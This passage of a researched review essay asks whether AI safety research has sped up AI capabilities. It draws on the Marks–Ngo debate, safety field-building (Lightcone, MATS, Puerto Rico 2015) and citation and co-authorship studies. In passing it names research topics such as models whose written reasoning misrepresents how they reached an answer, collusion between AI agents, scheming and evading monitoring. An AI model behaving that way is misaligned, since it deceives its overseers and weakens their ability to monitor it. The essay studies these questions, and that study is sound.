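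Marks also defends Christiano's decision to develop RLHF before more ambitious methods such as debate. Suppose a team trains a model using debates that people judge, and the model's answers improve. The improvement might come from the debates, or only from the people's judgements, which RLHF uses too. Without results from plain RLHF, the team couldn't tell which. Marks thinks that skipping simple methods almost always backfires.

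Using an idea to improve a real model is another way to test whether it works, and a persuasive theory may never be tested this way. Marks thinks Ngo is overconfident about recognising important research from arguments alone. He notes that Ngo often praises interpretability, even though many people in that field consider much of its progress illusory.

Marks accepts much of what Ngo says about acceleration. He thinks progress on alignment was bound to make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. For example, a model that ignores its instructions or invents an answer is badly aligned and hard to sell. But he thinks raw intelligence matters more in the competition between companies, so most of the commercial boom shouldn't be attributed to alignment.

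Marks's main complaint is that Ngo weighs the harm without properly weighing the benefits. Current models could cause a lot of damage but mostly don't, partly because they refrain from it. They often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they are useful for tasks with no simple score, such as investigating another model's behaviour. Marks thinks earlier alignment research probably deserves some of the credit for this, although he also describes much of it as luck. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of them to luck.

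Neither has a good way to separate luck from skill. This matters to Marks, who says his own career depends on the answer. He would have made many of the same choices as Christiano. If those choices made things worse, he accepts that he should change what he does rather than argue that this time will be different.

Ngo replied that he doesn't want to restrict which questions researchers may ask. He is happy with some research that is plainly relevant to capabilities, as long as its purpose is to explain something surprising. He contrasts this with engineering meant only to find out whether a method works, which he thinks teaches researchers very little. This partly answers Marks's objection, but it means Ngo would judge research by how curious and honest the researchers are. Funders and employers would find those qualities even harder to check than an effect on capabilities.

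### The weapons engineers

Ngo compared AI companies to the great powers before the First World War, each with reasonable-sounding reasons to arm itself. Marks answered that this comparison mainly applies to people who want their own company to win. He suggested that some safety researchers are more like engineers who improve weapons targeting in the hope of reducing civilian deaths, knowing that they are also making their army more effective.

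Ngo liked the analogy and extended it by imagining a movement that foresees the war and tries to prevent it. Some of its leaders join weapons departments, where they make targeting so precise that it attracts a wave of new military investment. Working on weapons then becomes the normal career for people who want to prevent the war. Members of the movement can no longer tell who is sincere and who is rationalising or lying, so they can't act together to stop anything.

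The analogy shows how a project that reduces harm when considered alone can have bad effects once it changes where money and people go, but it does not show that this happened in AI. The comparison is also imperfect because Marks hopes to learn how to keep more capable AI systems under control, whereas making a bomb more accurate doesn't teach an engineer how to control bombs that might one day choose their own targets.

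Marks suggested testing his own motives by asking how he would feel about other companies reading his research. If he would welcome it, he is probably not doing the work mainly to help Anthropic win. But he acknowledged that he has published less recently and that this might be a bad sign. Some of the work applies familiar methods to problems specific to Anthropic's training system, and publishing some of it would reveal proprietary details. Some also makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to make the case for publishing to colleagues who care more about the commercial race or worry about speeding up competitors.

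Ngo took this as support for the analogy, since weapons engineers would also have trouble publishing. Marks's explanation shows how closely safety and capabilities work can be connected at one company, but it doesn't imply bad motives. Either way, other safety researchers can't use or check results they never see. Marks says one of his favourite policies would require AI companies to devote substantial computing power to research they publish.

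Marks gives less support to some other common reasons for joining a company. He thinks speeding up one's preferred developer is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he considers taking a job to gain influence over company policy a weak plan. Alignment work on products often replaces work that the company would otherwise assign to staff who don't especially care about safety, he notes, so a safety researcher who does it may mostly free those colleagues for other projects. He still wants safety researchers to spend some time on products, because it teaches them how real training works and which simple fixes they have missed. He warns job applicants that company staff may mislead them about how much good they would do.

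### Why Irving left

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at AISI the following April. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined mainly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI and too few technical people were helping governments and companies coordinate. He believed most people at AI companies meant well, but that market forces constantly pushed them to put speed ahead of caution.

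Irving also acknowledged the central concern of Ngo's essay, writing that technical safety work inside companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the arguments that the benefits outweighed the risks were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". This is unusually direct testimony, since he had helped build language models at two companies. We can't tell from it how large the acceleration was, and he did not say that he regretted the work.

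Ngo gives Irving only a little credit for leaving, because a senior government job brings another kind of power. Ngo also has a personal connection to Irving. He writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that Resolution, an alignment organisation, offered him a job after he spoke to Irving and two others, then withdrew it because of his public political opinions.

When Irving moved to AISI, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, most of which he expected to fit better inside a company. By 2026 he thought this was "a bad take". In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that people at AI companies easily come to believe that the research best suited to a company is also the research that matters most. He thinks this, along with cultural preferences and some groupthink, has kept their safety work within a fairly narrow range of strategies. He was about to start a nonprofit alignment organisation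 when he wrote this, so he had a stake in arguing for independent research, but he was also criticising a view he had held while working at a company.

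## Meetings, offices and training programmes that moved people between the camps

Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind helped change what DeepMind worked on. Safety researchers and their funders have spent many millions of dollars helping people meet and change jobs in ways that might make AI safer. A conference can introduce an AI developer to a critic, a shared office lets them keep talking for months, and a training programme can help a newcomer find a job. These introductions can also bring AI companies money and staff.

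### DeepMind's first investor

The Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Demis Hassabis gave in August 2010 on different approaches to building AGI. He gave it at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco on the future of AI. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, owned the Summit's brand until Ray Kurzweil's Singularity University bought it in 2012, according to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. So Hassabis presented his plans at an event run by an organisation that worried about AGI.

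Hassabis also went to a party at the home of the investor Peter Thiel. Business Insider, retelling a New York Times report, says he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess, particularly how the bishop and the knight differ although players give them the same value. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

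These accounts are fairly good evidence that people worried about AI helped DeepMind find money, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind needed the help. Hassabis said he had prepared for the meeting with Thiel for a year, so without that help he would probably have looked for another way to reach him. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Thiel declined to invest more in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012. But if the price had risen that much, other investors must have been interested, and losing Thiel might have delayed DeepMind by a year or two rather than ended it.

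Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI risk, invested through a fund that joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Some retellings also list him with Thiel as an original backer, which exaggerates how much of the first money came from people worried about AI.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review* describes a much more deliberate attempt to bring the camps together. The institute hosted about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The guests included Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk.

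Max Tegmark, who organised the meeting, recalls in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, that the two sides mostly didn't talk to each other. Some AI researchers feared that warnings about AI would hurt their funding. Nick Bostrom, another guest, saw a risk that developers would unite in denying any danger, leaving safety researchers with ideas that nobody would put into practice. The organisers kept reporters away for three days, and Tegmark remembers that people who had thought each other crazy changed their minds over lunch and wine.

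The clearest result was the $10 million that Musk promised at the end of the meeting for a safety research grants programme. Tegmark credits the meeting with making safety a respectable subject at conferences such as NeurIPS. It may have helped, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out only months earlier and was already drawing attention to the subject, so their effects are hard to separate.

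It is harder to tell whether the Puerto Rico conference contributed to OpenAI's founding. Two of the company's founders, Musk and Sutskever, had attended the conference before OpenAI was announced in December 2015. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI instead of staying at Google. But nobody in these accounts says that the conference led to the company, and Sam Altman had not been able to attend.

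The documents show that the founders had safety in mind. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed that he, Musk and Sutskever sit on the board and that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Alton also reports that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This supports the claim that warnings about AGI encouraged someone to build it more than it supports the claim that one meeting did.

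Many of the guests later signed a set of principles, as did Altman and Dario Amodei. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Tegmark now thinks competition has compromised nearly all of them. The meeting made it easier for developers and their critics to agree on what companies should do, but agreement did little to protect them from later commercial pressure.

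### The Lightcone Offices

Oliver Habryka, the critic of RLHF, also ran an office for people trying to make AI safe. His organisation, Lightcone, opened it in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on threats to humanity's survival and for the overlapping communities of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who try to reason better. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) announced that the office would close on 24 March 2023.

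Between 500 and 600 people used Lightcone's office, including guests and partygoers, and more than 100 had roughly permanent access. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main office there. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. With staff time, the total was around $116,000 a month, or a little under $1,200 for each of 100 regulars. Lightcone admits that the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because it had started in a WeWork to open within three weeks.

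This was mainly a safety office, so it did not put the camps side by side as an AI company does. Habryka worried about less direct contact, writing in October 2022 that a lot of alignment research looked "suspiciously indistinguishable from capabilities research". He suspected that people had an incentive to describe the same project as both alignment and capabilities work, because this gained them credibility with effective altruists, many of whom were talented and socially close to leading capabilities researchers.

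He also felt that his community was adopting the status hierarchy of machine learning, a field whose incentives he thought were likely to lead to human extinction. People increasingly seemed to need advanced technical knowledge before they felt allowed to contribute. Several researchers he had considered promising told him they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

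Habryka acknowledged that his evidence was weak, because people who feel alienated as their community becomes more professional often invent principled reasons for preferring the old one. His list also contains no count of researchers who changed topics or moved into capabilities jobs. His testimony is useful because he watched the community closely for years, but it can't show how common the problem was.

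Some of the reasons for closing had little to do with AI. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022 amid fraud. Habryka thought the dishonesty was closer to the community's normal behaviour than most people would like to believe. The collapse greatly reduced his trust in the people he was supporting, but his October list shows he already had serious doubts. He also regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people.

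Ben Pace, who ran the office with him, had more practical complaints. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week there to understand what was going on, and that an office was hard to experiment with once people depended on it. He also came to choose members largely by their standing in the community, such as whether they had a major funder, even when he knew of no great work they had done. Selecting members this way will tend to reinforce whatever the funders already favour.

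Pace saw few new collaborations at the Lightcone office except between people who already had a long history. But the office was open for only about 19 months, and new neighbours on the Jussieu campus took at least two years to start collaborating more. Many of the office's members probably also knew each other already, which would have left fewer useful introductions to make.

Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other people, and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. One reader of the announcement, who had become much more optimistic that ordinary experimental work could solve alignment, thought the founders had greatly underestimated the good Lightcone did by helping people do that work. Another replied that even if alignment turned out to be easy, that wouldn't by itself show that Lightcone had helped. A third tried to reconcile the two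 views, arguing that training more experimental researchers may be worth speeding up AI somewhat if alignment is easy, but that if it is very hard, their work may speed up AI without solving the problem.

Lightcone went on to open Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. When a reader asked why this was better than the office, which had given free space to a large, fixed group, Lightcone replied that Lighthaven mostly charges its users, which makes them less inclined to flatter their hosts. Lighthaven hosts programmes and large events for several neighbouring communities, and only about 10 to 20 people work there permanently.

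### Where MATS graduates went

MATS, originally the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for a few months. It is based mainly in Berkeley, and some of its participants used the Lightcone office. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, MATS reports on a 2024 survey of people who took part between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

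The last figure represents one person. MATS originally reported 7% and then corrected it, because two of the five people had not finished the programme in time to count and two others had replied after the main survey. Including the two late replies gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because several other alumni also replied late and were not counted. According to MATS, two of the three jobs were at Anthropic, including one on the team that does pretraining, the initial training that gives a model most of its abilities. The third involved start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which shows how loosely people use the word "capabilities".

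A bigger problem is that only 46% of alumni replied. If one in ten of those who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share for all alumni would be about 6%. People who had left the field might well have been less interested in answering a survey about their careers in it.

Other figures suggest that 1.4% is too low. Someone reviewed the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, and roughly estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A member of the MATS team has since estimated that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% of alumni work on safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities.

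In its call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS itself reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. It gave more than 200 examples, including people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent research groups. By the time of its call for autumn 2026, more than 500 researchers had taken part, but MATS repeated the 80% figure for the same pre-2025 group, so it does not cover more recent graduates.

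None of these numbers measures how much of the "safety" work also makes models more capable. MATS says that people on safety teams at AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control. Someone who did the same job as the original RLHF researchers would therefore count as a success for safety, even if the work led to another product like ChatGPT.

### The argument from relative numbers

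*How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) responds to the worry that MATS supplies staff to capabilities teams. MATS estimated that one more typical graduate working on safety would offset 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers. It argued that safety had more easy problems left to solve, and that most capabilities researchers worked on things that didn't matter much, such as image generation. By that estimate, even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which MATS thought very unlikely, they would do little harm compared with the good the others did.

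Others make a similar argument with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This looks like an improvement even though half the graduates went into capabilities.

To test this, suppose dangerous AI will arrive after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. The table shows how long that takes and how much safety work gets done in the meantime.

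| Scenario | Years until dangerous AI | Researcher-years of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 average researchers join each side | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| Same, but each capabilities recruit does the work of ten | 6.7 | 10,000 |
| 800 join safety and 100 join capabilities, each of the 100 doing the work of ten | 9.1 | 16,400 |

The argument works well if the recruits are average, but the equal split fails if the capabilities recruits are exceptional. In that case the programme adds no safety work and brings dangerous AI more than three years closer. The comparison with a typical capabilities researcher is probably too generous to MATS, because an Anthropic pretraining team is one of the places where a capable person could do most to speed up AI, and Habryka thought that people who worry about AGI had been unusually good at building it.

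The eight-to-one ratio is much more reassuring. Even if each of the 800 safety recruits in the last scenario also sped up capabilities as much as an average capabilities researcher, there would be about 15,300 researcher-years of safety work before dangerous AI arrived, though it would arrive after 8.5 years instead of 10. This trade is worth welcoming if safety mostly needs more people, but perhaps not if it needs new laws or slow theoretical work that extra people can't speed up.

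The calculation also assumes that the programme changed everyone's career. MATS argues most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. If so, the programme would have done little extra harm through those who went into capabilities. But MATS also said its participants came mainly from AI safety and effective altruist communities, so many of those who went into safety might have done so without it. One alumnus thought MATS had probably led them into technical research and was unsure whether this was good.

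MATS is trying to get better evidence of its impact. It says in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research but that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would estimate what one additional participant achieves compared with what would have happened otherwise.

Funders are more confident. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by someone at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, cites surveys and conversations suggesting that past programmes had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. By the same reasoning, community-building may also deserve some blame for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders took part in that community's discussions. One critic thought that, with the three companies counted, the whole effort had probably been strongly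 harmful to date. Defenders replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly should count benefits as broadly, including the existence of a movement that had warned about AI for years.

A more useful suggestion from that debate was to look at the incentives people will face after a programme. Placing people where they gain by building more powerful AI, or by becoming powerful themselves, is riskier than placing them where they gain by helping others understand the situation accurately. By this standard, a graduate who joins an independent evaluator is very different from one who joins a company's safety team, though MATS's headline figure counts them together.

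### How newcomers learn what to think

These programmes influence where graduates work, and they also teach newcomers which problems matter. MATS participants seem to learn this from one another at least as much as from their mentors. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator. One alumnus most valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers".

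*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines this process across the wider field, covering career advice and online forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that the community's ways of recruiting people and of producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might get career advice from an organisation that considers AI the world's most pressing problem, read forecasts on a forum the adviser recommends, and enter a competition whose judges use the same forum. People who find the arguments unconvincing are likely to drop out, so those who remain may see more agreement than the evidence justifies.

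Ahmed and colleagues also point out that members of this community have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This helps explain how safety researchers and capabilities researchers at one company can share assumptions about AGI that most academics would dispute. It doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong. Other sciences also train students through supervisors who recommend reading, review papers and help with jobs, and the study doesn't test whether AI safety is more insular than those fields.

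MATS tries to limit this kind of deference. It asks participants to write a plan explaining which danger their research addresses and how the work would help, tells them to "download but don't defer" to mentors' views, and houses people from different research groups together. Several participants have changed mentors when their interests diverged. Pace's experience at the Lightcone office suggests that deference is hard to limit. One newcomer told him that they were looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano, but when he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they admitted they didn't know much about Yudkowsky.

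### Groups that kept apart

Some safety researchers avoided close contact with AI companies, partly because anyone who joins one brings it a reputation as well as skills. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that when Paul Christiano joined OpenAI, people treated the success of his predictions about AI as evidence for OpenAI's whole strategy. Ngo looked for public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there and found none.

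MIRI kept its distance from companies by choosing questions that had little to offer anyone building a product. Ngo recalls that it described its work in 2015 as looking for what researchers still couldn't solve even if the problem were far simpler, and that it later discouraged people from drawing direct links between its research and possible applications. MIRI was still interested in capabilities. As Ngo understands it, MIRI thought that systems built with ordinary machine learning were probably impossible to align, and used this to justify trying to build AGI itself.

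In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. About two years later, its leaders said that the research had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The research might have failed in public too, but secrecy kept outsiders from finding its mistakes early and left other researchers with little to learn from the attempt.

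Alignment of Complex Systems, the Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas for making AI more capable, had trouble raising money and keeping staff until 2025. Small research groups often have these problems, so silence may not have been the main cause, but a group can't impress funders or job applicants with results it has hidden.

The drawbacks of staying apart are much easier to see than the benefits. If another team published the same ideas a few months later, the Prague group gave up recognition to gain only a short delay. If nobody else has found them, the group may have delayed more capable agents by years, but it couldn't prove this without revealing the ideas. Funders who want researchers to hold back dangerous results would therefore have to pay for work they can't fully assess, or appoint someone they trust to read it in private.

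## What citation and co-authorship data show

Surveys and personal histories depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Publication records cover thousands of researchers, including many who would never answer a survey, but they are easy to overinterpret. A citation shows that somebody noticed an earlier paper, which they may have used, criticised or barely read. A joint paper shows that people worked together, but not which of them changed direction. Shared vocabulary suggests that two papers cover similar topics, but their authors may never have heard of each other, and the same word can have different meanings. For example, "alignment" sometimes means lining up two medical images.

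Nobody seems to have published a large-scale count of citations or joint papers between safety and capabilities researchers. The closest studies compare safety with AI ethics, a field that mainly studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. They show how to measure a divide between two research communities and how the measurement can go wrong, but not how close safety is to capabilities research.

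### Homophily among six researchers

Homophily is the tendency of researchers to work with people in their own group more often than they would by chance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen mostly work on safety, while Dara, Eli and Femi mostly work on AI ethics. Ana, Ben and Chen have each written a paper with the other two, which makes three links. Dara has written with Eli, Eli with Femi, and Chen with Dara.

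Five of the six links join people in the same field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those (75%) join two safety researchers. Three links involve an ethics researcher, and two of those (67%) join two ethics researchers. Both figures are below 83% because the one cross-field link, between Chen and Dara, is included in each field's count but only once in the total.

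Whether 83% is high depends on what chance would produce. Random links would give 40% on average, because only six of the 15 possible pairs among six people are in the same field. A common test keeps the links in place and reassigns the field labels at random. Two of the 20 possible assignments give a result as high as 83%, so a network this small could reach that figure by chance one time in ten.

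Another researcher, Gita, works on both subjects and has written papers with four of the others. Homophily is still 83% if one ignores her links, but it drops to 5/10, or 50%, if one counts them as links between different kinds of researcher.

### Safety and AI ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller measured this on a large scale in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On a test set, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but false alarms were common (41% for safety and 56% for ethics). They therefore used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

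Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label the papers. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. For the co-authorship network, they left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564.

Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, almost the same as the figures for the six invented researchers. With two groups of equal size, random links would give about 50% overall and 33% for each group. Shuffling the labels almost never produced figures this high.

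The divide is probably real, but the labels may exaggerate it. The labels come from people's papers, so two people who wrote both of their papers together will always get the same label. Shuffling breaks this match, so the real network would look unusually divided even if people chose co-authors without regard to field. The study of laboratories on the Jussieu campus avoided a similar problem by excluding joint papers when it compared what neighbours cited.

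It is also unclear how the calculation treated people who work on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network. The published percentages imply that about 17% of the links joined a "safety" author to an "ethics" author. Those links could not exist if every safety author had written only safety papers and every ethics author only ethics papers, so at least some of these people must have had mixed records. Gita's case shows how much the result depends on which group such people are assigned to.

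Roytburg and Miller then traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second result to 5% of papers, but the results table ranks authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. However, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4% with shuffled labels, because a few prolific people connect the whole network and would appear on most chains between almost any two groups. Homophily rose to 90.7% when the researchers removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, which is better evidence that well-connected people do much of the bridging.

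Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly less than the share for safety–ethics pairs. Much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% seems to come from how well connected safety researchers are to each other.

The collection contains no papers that are only about capabilities, so these data don't measure the distance between safety and capabilities researchers. Someone who wrote two papers on jailbreaks and twenty on training better agents would count as a safety author, and most of their capabilities co-authors would be missing. The same method could be used to study capabilities research, but the 83.1% figure doesn't apply there.

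Roytburg and Miller preferred joint papers to citations because writing together requires full engagement with a co-author's research, whereas citations are directional and a noisy sign of influence. But direction is useful for studying whether safety work accelerates capabilities research. A capabilities paper that cites a safety paper may have benefited from it, while a citation in the other direction is not evidence of whether safety work helped capabilities.

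### How close safety papers are to ordinary machine learning

Safety research had a lot in common with ordinary machine learning well before ChatGPT. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (*AI safety*, 2020) searched three databases for papers published up to 2019 on subjects such as interpretability, fairness, value alignment and reward hacking. They found that research had grown rapidly since 2015, mostly because of work on interpretability. "Classification" and "forecasting" were among the most common keywords. Reward hacking and interruptibility (building systems that people can safely interrupt) received much less attention.

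Juric and colleagues warned that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its results. A study based on journal and conference papers will therefore miss some of the research furthest from ordinary machine learning.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023, has the same limitation. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers (wrong or unusual data), including problems such as mislabelled training examples and poor classification accuracy. The most common contribution was an algorithm tested on data. Papers about extinction were in the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research is a natural extension of the engineering that makes aircraft and power stations reliable.

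That description is fair, but it partly results from the search, which looked for forms of "safe", "robust" and "align". Many machine-learning researchers call a method robust when it works on messy data. The work's closeness to engineering also doesn't show that it made AI safer. A classifier that copes better with mislabelled data may simply be more accurate, which is not a safety gain by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard.

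*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) later compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences. Only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks and errors on unfamiliar data. Topics found mostly in the safety papers included AI systems that improve themselves, collusion between agents, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Most mechanistic interpretability work appeared only in the safety papers. So did continual learning and self-supervised learning, which capabilities researchers use to train better models.

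Some of this overlap with capabilities comes from how the researchers collected the papers, because their sources included general AI research groups such as Google Research, Meta and OpenAI. As a result, the safety collection contains "Consistency Models", an OpenAI paper on generating images in fewer steps, which the researchers cite as an example of work related to malicious deepfakes. The paper would be counted as safety research in any citation analysis that used these labels.

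The same study found that most references between the two fields were superficial. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers referred to the other field. Of those, roughly 85% neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor connected its concerns with their own. A language model made these judgements, and its agreement with the researchers was modest until they had read its explanations and revised some of their own scores. Still, moderate errors wouldn't remove such a large gap between referring to a field and engaging with it.

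The wording of safety and ethics papers has also become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This could mean their topics are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making scientific papers sound alike.

### Safety's share of the main conferences

Safety papers have become much more common at the conferences where capabilities researchers publish. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences rather than at ethics conferences.

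Safety's share grew much more slowly under a broader definition. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) puts it at about 9% in 2022 and 12% in 2025, based on a keyword search at several of the same conferences that included topics such as discrimination and misinformation. The share grew by about a third in those three years, compared with thirteenfold in five years under the narrow definition. The narrow figures are more useful for studying safety-washing because Silva and Oduro counted ordinary reliability work separately from safety. But these figures can't show how many of the new safety papers mainly improved capabilities, because a paper's title and abstract show only how its authors present the work.

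Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) made up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. Control, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities and biological risks accounted for only 28 of 2,182 papers. Calls for papers from mixed workshops on agents cover a similarly narrow range of topics. However, the count leaves out workshops, preprints, industry reports and the conferences' separate benchmark programmes, so it would miss much of the work that METR and AI companies do on dangerous capabilities.

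Publishing at the same conferences as capabilities researchers has also not led most safety researchers to study AI systems in use. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, while 94% relied on automated metrics. Testing a safety method on a capable agent in a realistic setting could also expose its weaknesses, but these figures give little sign that grounding of either kind has become common.

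Safety's rising share has several possible explanations. Safety researchers may be submitting more papers to these conferences, capabilities researchers may be taking up safety topics, or people may be describing similar work differently. Tracking individual authors over time would help distinguish them.

### How to study citations between safety and capabilities

Two recent studies trace influence between fields, but neither measures how safety research affects capabilities research. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that papers on the safety of language models influenced more than four scientific fields on average, but it counted fields such as medicine and didn't separate safety from capabilities within computer science. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) traced references to AI research through about 12.8 million papers in other disciplines. Analyzing enough papers is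 therefore feasible, but labelling them as safety or capabilities research is hard.

Researchers could start with Silva and Oduro's categories and add one for dual-use papers. They should record a paper's stated aim separately from any gain it reports on capability benchmarks, because safety-washing is a mismatch between the two. Two different language models could do the labelling, with people checking a random sample. Silva and Oduro's human reviewer checked only cases where the two models disagreed, so errors that both models made went unnoticed. The labellers shouldn't see authors, employers or reference lists, because if a paper is labelled "safety" for citing MIRI, the study will inevitably find that safety papers cite MIRI.

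The collection should include preprints and posts on research forums, where a lot of safety work first appears. Researchers would then need to adjust for the size of each field. Suppose a new safety paper could cite 200 earlier safety papers and 4,000 earlier capabilities papers, and it cites 10 of the former and 30 of the latter. Three-quarters of its references are to capabilities research, but it cites 5% of the available safety papers and only 0.75% of the available capabilities papers. Relative to the size of each field, it cites safety research nearly seven times as often as capabilities research.

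*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a review of AI systems that draw conclusions from tables, compared how often works cited others with the same label and others with a different one. It counted only pairs in which the first work was recent enough to cite the second. Works cited 10.6% of the available works with their own label and 1.8% of those with a different label. The review then shuffled the labels 10,000 times and found that this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

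Next, someone would have to classify each citation by purpose, since many are superficial. The table shows how a few kinds of citation would bear on the three outcomes.

| Citing paper | What it takes from the cited paper | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A training method or diagnostic test from safety research | Acceleration |
| Safety | A capable agent on which a safety method fails and is then improved | Grounding |
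| Safety | A way to raise general performance, reported as a safety gain | Safety-washing |

Researchers could test whether shared venues cause such citations by counting the citations before and after an event in which chance decided who met whom, such as the cancelled political science conference or a workshop that assigns discussion groups at random. They would need the same counts for similar people who did not meet.

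Comparing papers on the same topic from the same few months would reduce the effect of field-wide trends, such as growing interest in agents. Matching authors by employer and earlier citation counts would help account for the attention that famous laboratories attract. Researchers should also analyse self-citations separately. For example, InstructGPT used the PPO algorithm, but John Schulman worked on both, so this link is weak evidence that ideas spread between different people.

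Acceleration would still be difficult to measure. One could estimate how much time a safety technique saved by recording how long an unconnected group took to publish an equivalent. But once a technique is public, other groups have less reason to develop their own version. The delay would be longer than if the original had never appeared, so the estimate would exaggerate the acceleration.

Unpublished work would bias the results the other way, because citations miss any safety research it draws on. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used process supervision to train o1, so a citation count can't show whether that safety research contributed to the model. If companies publish less about how they train their models, citations will miss even more of what they take from safety research.

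## How work with capable agents has improved safety research

Citation counts can show that safety researchers use capable agents, but not whether this improves their research. If it does, researchers should be testing predictions on real systems, where a wrong theory can fail. They should find dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model, or soon afterwards. Their new methods should beat simple ones, in line with Marks's argument for trying plain RLHF before debate, and other people should be able to reproduce their results.

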